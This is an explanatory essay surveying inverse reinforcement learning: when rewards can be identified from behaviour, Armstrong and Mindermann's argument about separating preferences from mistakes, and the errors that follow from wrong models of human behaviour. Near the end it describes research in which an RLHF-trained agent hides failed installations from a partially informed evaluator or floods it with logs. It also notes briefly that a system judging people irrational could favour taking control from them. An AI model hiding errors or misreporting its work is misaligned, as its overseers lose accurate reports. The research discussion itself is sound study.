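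Cao and colleagues show that observing Boltzmann-rational people in two environments is often enough to identify the reward function. A single environment can also be enough if two people with the same reward function differ in patience. Suppose a second person shares the reward function of the person in the café example but has γ = 0.9. If the true rewards are correct, this person also walks to the café and usually stays. If the shaped rewards are correct, this person gives more weight to the future unpleasantness of staying at the café, so they would do best to stay at home, and to leave the café at once if they started there.

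The theorem requires the two decision problems to be "value-distinguishing", meaning that no non-constant potential can change the reward while leaving behaviour in both problems unchanged. If that holds, either one reward function fits both people, up to an added constant, or none does. If none does, the two people do not share a reward function or the model of their behaviour is wrong. Finding one that fits doesn't prove that they share it, because two people with different motives might still happen to fit the same reward function.

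*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the requirement into a test that a computer can run. For two people who differ only in their discount factors, the test takes one action's table of transition probabilities, subtracts each other action's table from it, and stacks the results. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stack has rank n − 1, where n is the number of states and the rank is the number of independent rows. In the café example, the difference between staying and walking has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). One is the negative of the other, so the rank is 1, as required for two states. A similar test covers people in different environments, and the original and swapped cafés together pass it.

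In simulations, 100 out of 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions passed the test. Two versions of a 100-cell grid, in which movements went astray with different probabilities, also passed, and Rolland and colleagues recovered the grid's true reward up to a constant. The simulated experts obeyed the assumed model exactly and shared one reward function. Finding two real people who want the same things and differ only in patience would be much harder. Watching one person before and after a change in their surroundings avoids that difficulty, but only if the change doesn't affect their preferences. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments are barely different enough, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward.

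A known deadline can also reduce the ambiguity. If the person in the café example knows that the next step is the last, their choice depends only on immediate reward. At home, they would then be indifferent between staying and walking under the true rewards, but would gain 2 by walking under the shaped rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a known deadline can identify the reward up to a constant. This requires that the rewards stay the same over time, that the observer knows what the final state is worth, and that the person can reach every state and spread their time across the states in sufficiently varied ways.

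Some ambiguity remains however many people and environments we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, which is one that changes regardless of what anyone does. Suppose the weather varies in the café example, and add 3 to every reward on sunny days. The person can't affect how many sunny days there are, so every policy gains the same amount on average and their behaviour doesn't change. Watching them in a rainier town would not help. Their choices could show whether they prefer the café to home when it is sunny, but not whether they enjoy sunshine.

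### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that what an inferred reward must get right depends on its use. If developers want a car to imitate a driver, they need a reward that helps it do so, and it matters little whether that reward matches the driver's motives. If they want to know what the driver cares about, a reward that predicts every turn but misrepresents those motives is a failure. Skalse and Abate write mainly about this second use and also study what happens when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong.

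Comparing policies within one environment is a safer use of an inferred reward. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show that the observer can measure how much better one policy is than another without knowing which candidate reward is true. Shaping changes the value of all policies by the same amount from a given starting state, so the difference between them stays the same. For someone who starts at the café, staying for good is worth 2 and going home for good is worth 0 under the true rewards. Under the shaped rewards the values are −2 and −4, so staying is still better by 2.

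An observer can therefore use the logarithms of the choice probabilities as stand-in rewards and get the right differences. They also predict how a Boltzmann-rational person would respond if an option disappeared, such as a button on a website, as long as the remaining actions kept the same effects. These stand-ins generally fail if the effects of actions or the discount factor change.

Transfer to a new environment is harder because shaping can hide the part of the reward that depends on where actions lead. We cannot check that part in the original environment, but it matters in the new one. The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes. Cao and colleagues conclude that predicting the effects of a new policy may require knowing the specific rewards people face.

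Still, transfer does not always require knowing the full reward function. Rolland and colleagues find that every reward that fits the observed people's behavior also gives an optimal policy in a new environment exactly when watching another expert there would rule out no more candidate rewards. The swapped café does not meet this condition if the observer has seen only the original.

In one of their simulations, an agent moved across a grid while a randomly changing wind pushed it. The reward was unidentifiable because the wind was exogenous. After observing four experts under different wind patterns, the researchers could still train an agent to behave optimally under a new pattern. The remaining ambiguity was about how much the agent liked each wind, which didn't affect its best actions because it couldn't control the wind. A system that could control the wind would need to know this, just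 as a system choosing which town a person should live in would need to know whether they enjoy sunshine.

### What a normalisation assumes

When researchers need one reward function, they often add a normalisation, a condition that picks one candidate out of the set. Econometricians usually fix the reward of one anchor action in each state, typically at 0, a practice Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar. In Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine, the anchor is replacement, with its cost taken as given.

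The calculation first uses the ratio of the choice probabilities in each state to find the difference in value between every other action and the anchor. Since the anchor's immediate reward is known, its value depends only on the states that follow, which gives a set of equations for the value of every state. Subtracting the discounted future value from each action's total value then leaves its immediate reward.

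For the person who walks to the café 59 per cent of the time and stays there 79 per cent of the time, this method gives a different result for each choice of anchor. Setting the reward for walking to 0 in both places returns the true rewards. Setting the reward for staying to 0 in both places gives 1 for walking to the café and −2 for leaving it. Both sets of rewards fit the observed behaviour exactly. But if the effects of the two actions at home are swapped, a person acting on the first set goes to the café, while a person acting on the second walks in circles.

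Kang calls the anchor condition a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit the behaviour that the model can represent. This is true in the environment where the data were collected. But when researchers use the reward in a new environment, the condition becomes a factual claim about the person, in this case that walking is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself. Such a claim is sometimes justified. For example, van der Laan and colleagues mention an outside option, such as buying nothing, to which an analyst might reasonably assign an immediate reward of zero.

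Van der Laan and colleagues recently made estimation under a normalisation more precise. They allow any condition that fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy, including the anchor condition. Their method estimates the policy and the environment with flexible machine learning, corrects the resulting bias, and provides valid confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the normalised reward. But if the normalisation is false, more data will narrow those intervals around the wrong values.

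Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a least-squares rule to select one "canonical" reward and prove how accurately finite data can recover it. They say that this selects a representative reward but does not remove the underlying ambiguity. Being selected by the rule does not make a reward more likely to be the person's own.

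Restrictions on the form of the reward go further than normalisations because they exclude some behaviour altogether. One common restriction treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Rolland and colleagues applied it to a 400-state model of a firm's investment decisions, in which exogenous productivity shocks made the unrestricted reward unidentifiable. They could recover the reward exactly once they assumed that it depended on three known features: sales, existing capital and new investment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also assume known features when they analyse how quickly estimates improve with more demonstrations, and extend the theory of identifiability beyond finite sets of states and actions. Such results are only as reliable as the list of features. If the firm's managers also enjoy running a large company,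 for example, the three weights will misdescribe what they want.

Another restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. Adversarial IRL, a method that trains one network to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an imitator's, uses this restriction to try to separate the reward from the potential. Kang shows that the separation works only if the environment involves no chance, its states are suitably connected and training reaches an exact optimum. The restriction may also be false, which can sometimes be detected from the data. In the café example, the person always chooses between being at the café and being at home on the next step, wherever they are now. If the reward depended only on the place, they would walk to the café from home as often as they stay at the café, but the observed figures are 59 and 79 per cent.

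## Preferences of a person whose rationality is unknown

The results so far assume that the observer knows how a person turns rewards into choices, either faultlessly or by the Boltzmann formula. But people also forget things, follow habits and misjudge risks, and an observer may not know which of these failings a person has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer from behaviour without assuming anything about the person's rationality.

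Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner maps any reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases. The person's policy is π = p(R). The observer knows the environment and the complete policy and has to infer p and R from them, which Armstrong and Mindermann call decomposing the policy.

Suppose Omar has lunch at a canteen that serves soup and pie, and he orders soup every day. His friends believe that he prefers soup on cold days and pie on warm days, but that he settled on one dish long ago and no longer thinks about it. In their account, his reward is 1 for soup on a cold day or pie on a warm day, and 0 otherwise. His planner selects the single dish that would bring the most reward over the year, and he orders it every day. Most days are cold, so he always orders soup.

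Someone else might claim that Omar loves pie and hates soup. This also fits his behaviour if his planner orders soup whatever his rewards are. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises this example. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy.

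Watching a person in several environments removes much of the ambiguity about their rewards if they are known to be rational, but it doesn't help if their rationality is unknown. If the canteen adds a salad bar, a planner that ignores rewards can return whatever Omar does there too. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong points out that when two explanations predict the same behaviour, no observation changes their relative probability. He compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist could use either theory and make the same predictions, but an assistant that acts on Omar's supposed hatred of soup will order him a different lunch from one that acts on his friends' account.

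### How bad the wrong guess can be

The regret of a policy is the gap between the reward it collects and the most that any policy could collect. Suppose an assistant orders either soup or pie for Omar's lunch, and each dish may be worth anything from −1 to 1 to him. The largest possible regret is 2, when the assistant orders a dish worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it orders soup, its regret may be 2, because Omar may hate soup, love pie and have an odd planner. If it tosses a fair coin, its average regret is 1 whether he loves soup and hates pie or the reverse.

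Behaviour alone cannot rule out either a reward function or its negative, so no policy can guarantee a regret below half the maximum. The largest regret, M, occurs for some policy under some reward function R. That policy must be the worst one under R, so M is the gap between the best and worst scores under R. Any policy's regret under R is how far it scores below the best, and its regret under −R is how far it scores above the worst. These two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

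Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues on AI systems that observe a corrupted version of their reward. The machine-learning conference NIPS accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in 2018 and published the reviews of the submitted draft. One reviewer thought that carrying the bound over had taken little work, and advised them to emphasise their result about simplicity instead. The bound covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show that a large regret is likely.

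### Three explanations that fit anyone

The planner that ignores a love of pie looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that trying to eliminate it with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, makes matters worse, because some very simple explanations fit everybody and are useless. They construct three such explanations, shown here for Omar below his friends' account.

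| Planner | Reward on cold days | Reward on warm days | Order by an assistant that maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit: orders the best single dish every day | Soup 1, pie 0 | Soup 0, pie 1 | Soup when cold, pie when warm |
| Indifferent: orders soup whatever the rewards | Soup 0, pie 0 | Soup 0, pie 0 | Either dish |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | Soup 1, pie 0 | Soup 1, pie 0 | Soup every day |
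| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | Soup −1, pie 0 | Soup −1, pie 0 | Pie every day |

The greedy explanation's reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. This looks sensible for Omar, who may simply like soup, but if he once puts salt in his coffee by mistake, he gets a reward of 1 for that too. As Armstrong said in a short talk, explanations of this kind imply that every decision of our lives was the best we could have made.

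Armstrong and Mindermann compare explanations by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a given programming language. A typical simplicity prior halves an explanation's initial probability for every extra bit of program, so an explanation whose program is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely.

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. That instruction is short, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
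2. Given the policy, a short program can build each of the three pairs. For the indifferent pair, it writes "return this policy, whatever the reward" and adds a reward of 0.
3. The three pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are, so it is considerably more complex.

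Writing K for complexity, the first three steps amount to

K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂

where (p, R) is any pair that fits, and c₁ and c₂ are the lengths of the two short programs. The fourth step is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it as one.

Another result holds without the conjecture. The negative of a planner p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), which means it reverses the sign of every reward before planning. If p and R produce the policy, so do −p and −R, because the two reversals cancel. Omar's friends say he looks for the best single dish. In the reversed account he looks for the worst one, and he dislikes soup on cold days and pie on warm days. An assistant that believed this would bring him pie when it was cold and soup when it was warm. A short program can convert either account into the other, so the two are about equally complex.

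### The choice of language and the cost of computing

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair needs an extremely long program. They therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps of the construction, such as finding the largest of several numbers, have short programs. Such a language could also have short names for human goals and failings. The reasonable pair might then have the shortest program, but the next shortest would be longer by at most the length of the programs for those steps.

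Armstrong and Mindermann leave the meaning of "short enough" to intuition. The reviewer who had questioned the regret bound also pointed out that the result is unimpressive if the allowance is large, and asked for an upper limit. An allowance of 100 bits multiplies the number of possible programs by 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number, so being within 100 bits of the minimum may not mean much.

Program length also does not account for running time, although a brain has limited time to decide. The greedy explanation seems slow, because to choose among ten dishes its planner has to run Omar's whole policy ten times to find which dish earns the reward of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider two measures that add either the running time or its logarithm to the length of the program. The indifferent pair does just as well on these measures, because its planner never uses the reward and takes about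 as long as the policy itself. The greedy pair still does well if planners may read the program that computes the reward, since a planner can then find the policy inside that program and run it once.

Penalising the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But an observer could then use the indifferent explanation for some states and the greedy one for others, which spreads the complexity between the two parts without making the overall explanation more sensible.

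### Whether the reasonable explanation is complex

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Armstrong and Mindermann support this step partly by pointing to how much a full account of human error would have to contain. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to explain that difference and include how susceptible each person is. It would also depend on judgements that vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which answers to some questions about gambles are rational, and some change their minds when they hear the arguments.

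The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that all this shows only that the reasonable pair is complex. The argument also needs that pair to be more complex than the shortest program for the policy, which may be enormous too, since it has to reproduce everything a brain would do. Perhaps the shortest way to generate Omar's behaviour is to write down his goals and his ways of failing at them and run the two together. The degenerate pairs would then contain that program and be slightly longer than it. The first three steps do not rule this out.

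Kokotajlo also argued that the same reasoning would imply that Occam's razor is useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one can build degenerate explanations there too, such as empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens.

Armstrong answered that predicting events corresponds to predicting the policy, and he agrees that simplicity can help with that, but splitting the policy into wants and mistakes is a separate task. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also need their split, between laws and initial conditions, to say what would have happened under different conditions. If the law is a list of actual events, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so the theory implies that publishing nuclear launch codes would have been harmless. This is a fair point about counterfactuals,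 but a physicist can often set up the different conditions and see what happens, while in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether the reasonable pair contains much more information than the policy alone. The pair determines both the policy and a bias function, which gives the size of the person's mistake in each state. Armstrong compared it to a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures. If the second picture is complicated and partly independent of the first, the file must be larger than one that contains only the first. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong has to prove, because if the shortest program for the policy already contains the person's goals and failings, the bias function would add almost nothing to its length. Armstrong accepted that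 this was possible, but took the failure to find any simple way to derive biases from behaviour as evidence against it.

Kokotajlo's view of what the paper proves is the stronger one. The fourth step is a claim about how brains work, and one of the conference's reviewers complained that the paper contains no experiment with people. The reviewer who had asked for a limit on the allowance at first considered the step an unjustified assumption, but found it convincing after reading the authors' response. Even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, it would not help an observer much. The reasonable pair would be simpler by only the few bits it takes to wrap a policy in an indifferent planner, and using another language might reverse that small difference. Kokotajlo himself suspects that simplicity is insufficient, because the shortest description of a brain will probably have many parts that don't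 divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

### Radical interpretation

Philosophers were studying a similar problem decades earlier. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Donald Davidson considers an interpreter who doesn't understand a speaker's language. The interpreter cannot start from a detailed list of the speaker's beliefs, so has to work out some of those beliefs along with what the speaker means. Lewis (1974) extends the problem to desires in *Radical Interpretation*. He imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, past and present, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means.

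Lewis's answer relies on principles he finds in common sense. His rationalization principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to provide good reasons for his behaviour. If Karl's arm goes up, he should have beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea. On its own, this principle would favour the greedy explanation, which gives Omar a perfect reason for salting his coffee. The principle of charity prevents this by requiring an interpreter to represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, which in practice means what we would believe and desire in his place. More precisely, Lewis looks for one set of basic values that would lead to roughly our desires given our beliefs, and to roughly Karl's desires given his. People don't value salty coffee for its own sake, so a charitable interpreter looks for a false belief, such as that the salt was sugar.

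Charity also affects how an observer can use what people say. If Omar says that he would prefer pie on warm days, an indifferent planner could have produced that sentence along with the soup orders, because his policy includes his speech. The sentence supports his friends' account only if Omar usually tells the truth and knows what he likes. Lewis has a separate principle of truthfulness for the first assumption.

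Lewis treats charity as partly a definition and partly an empirical claim. By definition, a person's system of beliefs and desires must more or less conform to the principles to count as one. The empirical claim is that nearly every human being has such a system. Davidson treats conforming to the principles as part of what it is to have a mind. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he holds that attributing beliefs correctly requires sensitivity to normative principles of coherence and rationality.

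The empirical part is hard to test independently. To check whether Omar's basic values resemble other people's, an observer would have to find out what those people want, which also requires charity. Once observers accept some such principle, they can discover a great deal, including that a particular person is unusual. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis says that his original question was "unduly individualistic", and would have been the right one if Karl were a unique being.

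Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, object that charity depends on who exercises it. Three interpreters with different desires and evidence will give three different accounts of the same person. Lewis anticipated part of this objection. To the complaint that his standard is only our opinion, he replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a good answer for someone who has to interpret Karl, but it doesn't make the interpreters agree. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also argue that any procedure based on existing decision theories either leaves several interpretations open, doesn't apply to ordinary people, or uses information that an interpreter with only physical facts could not have.

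Armstrong and Mindermann make their own connection with philosophy through David Hume, who argued that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be the case. They treat behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". In terms of probability, the chance of observing policy π given reward R is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p)·P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Without the probabilities P(p), the left side has no value, and the observer cannot begin to learn about R.

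The formula is correct, but the comparison with Hume fits only some versions of the problem. The claim that Omar wants pie on warm days is about his psychology, and the missing premise, about how he makes decisions, may be too. If preferences are mental states, as Hausman holds, there may be a fact about which planner Omar has, even if his behaviour doesn't reveal it. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" appears if a mistake means a departure from how someone ought to reason. Then two observers could know everything about Omar's brain and still disagree about whether ordering from habit is an error or a sensible way to save effort.

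In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues for the stronger view that a person's preferences are an interpretation observers adopt, not a fact about the person. He compares this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of treating a chess program as if it had goals. A reader called Veedrac replied with an analogy to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, but some things are objectively hotter than others either way. Likewise, people may objectively prefer happiness to agony even though a reward function can be written with either sign. Armstrong answered that an outside observer without human instincts would not find any particular set of preferences in us. The analogy does show that he needs a further argument, because a theorem about which pairs fit a policy doesn't cover facts that the policy leaves out.

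### Adding what behaviour leaves out

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observations cannot supply. Better prediction does not remove this need, which is why Christiano thinks inferring goals stays hard even with unlimited data on behaviour. A perfect prediction of Omar's orders only allows a system to copy them. To choose better than Omar, the system needs a model of his mistakes to determine which of his choices to keep. Christiano doubts that such a model would be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. He adds that if researchers did find a principled answer to what the brain optimises, it would most likely be reproductive success, which is not what they are looking for.

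A wrong model of a person's mistakes can also justify interference. A commenter on Armstrong's post about preference uncertainty describes someone who drinks coffee every morning but would rather not need it. A system might correctly classify the coffee as a limitation and help the person drink less. It might also reason that, because people who try heroin then behave as if they want it, never having tried it is a mistake. Both conclusions fit everything the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system that regards a person as irrational can usually gain, by its own estimate, from taking control away from them.

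Simple assumptions can rule out some explanations. If Omar does better than someone who chooses at random, the anti-greedy explanation is false, and if he cares about something, the indifferent one is false too. Armstrong has said two bits of information are enough to exclude all three degenerate pairs. But he expects other pairs that are almost as bad to take their place, and thinks someone who kept excluding them would end up specifying the right answer by hand. Researchers have also tried to learn a planner from data, starting from one that is close to Boltzmann-rational. Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they are good enough for designing a city or running a company.

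Another proposal is to examine how the person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice has three kings and two tens, counting the shared cards. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and be relying on his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If she wants the money, her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half; if she wants to lose, it estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. Someone who could read the procedure could therefore tell which reward function she has.

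This works because the reader trusts the procedure's labels, such as "cards" and "Bob's behaviour". Brains have no labels, so a neuroscientist would need a way to tell what each part represents. There may also be no part that corresponds to preferences, if the division between wants and failings exists only in an observer's description. Evidence from the brain can still rule out many explanations that fit behaviour. For example, if Omar's brain compares the dishes before he orders, the indifferent planner is a poor description of how he chooses.

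People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, even without brain scans. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong suggests that evolution gave us machinery for modelling other people as creatures like ourselves, and that developers would have to get something similar into an AI system. A system that already understood human concepts might need only a brief instruction, such as to treat the psychology literature as roughly true. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes his later research programme, which starts from simple comparisons that people make within their own mental models of a situation. It then sorts these partial preferences by level, so that preferences about preferences come first, and combines them into a single utility function.

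Shared judgements are most useful where they are nearly unanimous. Almost everyone would say that Omar did not want salt in his coffee. Fewer would agree on whether he should have pie on warm days if he has never complained about the soup, and his own answer might depend on how they asked him.

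## Errors from a wrong model of human behaviour

We cannot tell from behaviour alone what a person wants and how they fall short of it, so every usable method assumes a model of how people behave. Most methods assume that people are rational apart from random noise. People actually depart from rationality in systematic ways, so these models are misspecified, meaning that they do not match how people behave. The harm depends on which part of the model is wrong.

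### Giving in at the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone walking to lunch in a small simulated town with a vegetarian café and two identical doughnut shops. The walker ignores the nearer doughnut shop, sets off on the shortest path to the café, and then turns into the other doughnut shop on the way. This route is inefficient whether the walker wanted doughnuts or a healthy meal.

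Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the discounting. Someone who discounts like this may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

Suppose k = 1, so that a payoff t steps away is divided by 1 + t. A doughnut brings 10 when eaten and −8 one step later, and the café's meal brings 5 at each of those times. At the start, the café is five steps away and the doughnut shop on the route is three. The meal is worth 5/6 + 5/7, or about 1.5, and a doughnut from that shop is worth 10/4 − 8/5, or 0.9. A doughnut from a nearer shop, two steps away, is worth only 1.3, so the walker sets out for the café. At the door of the shop on the route, with the café still two steps away, the doughnut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the meal about 2.9, so the walker goes in. Without discounting, the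 meal is worth 10 and the doughnut 2.

Evans and colleagues call this walker naive. A sophisticated walker with the same preferences foresees the temptation and avoids the shop by taking a longer route to the café.

Evans and colleagues infer preferences by considering many combinations of utilities, beliefs, noise and discounting, and using Bayes' rule to find which of them make the observed path likely. For the naive path, either the walker's choices are very noisy or the walker is naive. A naive walker must value the café more than the doughnuts, or they would not have headed there, but not so much more that they would have resisted the doughnuts.

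The choice of model matters most when the same person eats out three times, going twice to the doughnut shop and once to the café by the long route. Under a model with only random noise, the inference is that the person prefers doughnuts and went to the café by mistake. Under the model that allows for time-inconsistency, the probability that the person prefers the café is 0.59, and it rises if high noise has a lower prior probability. This is because an attempt to avoid temptation explains the long detour better than a random mistake does.

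Evans and colleagues also asked people to interpret the same paths. One group of 120 participants had already seen the walker go to the café twice and knew the walker had accurate information. They rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the best explanation. Another 50 participants judged the three lunches, and 54 per cent said the person preferred the café. The reported margin of error is 7 points, so this result does not rule out an even split. Agreement with human judges also does not show that an inference is correct, and Evans and colleagues want future work to find another standard.

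### Preference or belief

When participants did not know what the walker knew, false beliefs became a more popular explanation than temptation. Some suggested that the walker had not known about the nearer doughnut shop. Others explained the long route by suggesting that the walker had gone to a noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation fits the paths only for a narrow range of utilities.

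Beliefs and preferences can trade off exactly. Suppose a driver takes a scenic road that lasts 30 minutes, although a shorter road takes 20. If the short road turns out to be closed, turning back makes the trip 60 minutes. Let p be the driver's probability that it is closed, and let s be the number of minutes the driver would give up for the scenery. The short road takes 20 + 40p minutes on average, so the scenic road is the better choice when

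s > 10 − 40p

A driver who takes the scenic road while sure that the short road is open must value the scenery at more than 10 minutes. One who thinks there is an even chance that the short road is closed will take the scenic road even if they dislike the scenery slightly. Watching the same trip again doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the value the driver places on the scenery (s) or the probability they give to a closure (p), unless the driver learns something in the meantime. If a sign announces that the short road is open and the driver still takes the scenic one, a preference for the scenery becomes much more likely.

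In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give everyday examples. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a method that assumes people have full knowledge infers that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their password, the method infers that they enjoy resetting it. A person who takes an ineffective drug may believe it works, have picked up the wrong packet, or want its side effects.

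### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. A robot that knew the shopper saw only one pack would learn nothing about their taste in peanuts, because the purchase involved no comparison.

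Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids, each with a goal in one corner and patches of lava to avoid. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from one set of options, and a robot interpreted the route as if it had been chosen from a different set. The researchers ran 24 cases for each kind of error and measured how much less true reward the robot earned than a robot that used the right set.

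The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so the mistake often did not make the robot's behaviour worse. When the best route was in both sets, assuming too few options tended to make the robot overconfident about the reward, and assuming too many tended to make it underconfident. Freedman and colleagues prove that these two errors cancel on average if the person would choose the same thing from either set and the robot is as likely to make one error as the reverse. This result does not apply to the peanut case, because the shopper would have chosen differently after seeing both packs.

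The largest losses came when the person's options and those the robot assumed each included some missing from the other, and only the robot thought the best route was available. In the extreme case, the person chose the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot concluded the opposite of the truth. In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues had the simulated person consider only routes that end at the goal, which is a plausible habit. The person therefore took a long route through lava without considering a shorter one that avoided it. The robot took this as evidence that the person didn't mind lava much, and its loss was 0.666. A robot can notice that it has assumed the wrong options only if the person does something it had thought impossible.

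*Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) shows when purchase totals can reveal how many people overlook options. The analyst knows which options each type of person might choose, but not how often each type chooses each option or how common each type is. Apart from rare coincidences, the analyst can work out how common each type is from the totals if and only if every type can be paired with a different option that it might choose.

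Suppose attentive shoppers always buy the cheap peanuts and inattentive ones always buy the flashy pack. Each type can be paired with its own pack, so the flashy pack's share of sales is the share of inattentive shoppers. If some shoppers see both packs and prefer the flashy one, there are three types but only two packs, so the pairing fails and more sales data cannot separate taste from inattention. Kops and colleagues find that observing choices on several occasions can help. For example, moving the cheap pack to eye level might change what inattentive shoppers buy without affecting those who prefer the flashy one.

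### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who evaluate AI systems often lack information too. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study RLHF when the evaluator sees only a record of what the system did. They assume the evaluator forms a belief about what happened and compares records by the Bradley–Terry formula, using the average total reward under that belief as the score. Standard RLHF assumes the evaluator saw everything, so it learns to reward records that look good.

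In one of their examples, an AI agent can install software and hide any error messages. A successful installation is worth 6, no attempt is worth 0, a failure shown in the log is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −8. Installation succeeds half the time, so installing is worth 1 on average if errors are left visible and −1 if they are hidden.

When the log shows no result, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or made no attempt. If the evaluator gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.25, such a log seems worth −2, which is better than a reported failure. Installing with errors hidden then seems worth 2, and training favours it. This changes only if the evaluator gives a hidden failure a probability above 0.5.

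An evaluator who is too suspicious can instead lead the agent to report too much. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and the evaluator suspects that the agent did nothing when the log shows no message. The agent can gain approval by printing a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

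Lang and colleagues call the hidden errors deceptive inflation and the long log overjustification. Deceptive inflation increases the evaluator's overestimation of the agent's performance, which makes the agent look better. Overjustification reduces the evaluator's underestimation but lowers the true reward. The researchers prove that if what happened fully determines the record, any worse policy that RLHF prefers to the truly best one involves at least one of the two. The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, but such an evaluator would hardly need the record.

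Lang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, modelling the evaluator's beliefs, in four small tests with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF produced the wrong policy in all four, and the corrected method produced the right one in three. Their theory did not guarantee one of those successes, which they attribute to luck. In the failed test, a successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent had been set to hide errors. The comparisons therefore revealed only the average value of the two cases and could not exclude a high reward for hiding errors. This ambiguity can change which policy is best in the original environment, whereas potential shaping cannot.

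When no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred rewards. But real evaluators differ in their beliefs, and few have a belief about everything a complex system did. Lang and colleagues instead suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them.

### When a wrong model still gives the right answer

Skalse and Abate study which errors in a model of human behaviour are tolerable. Roughly, an error is tolerable if every reward function the model could infer from the person's real behaviour is equivalent to the true one. They consider a weaker form of equivalence, where the two reward functions have the same best policies, and a stronger form, where they rank all policies the same way.

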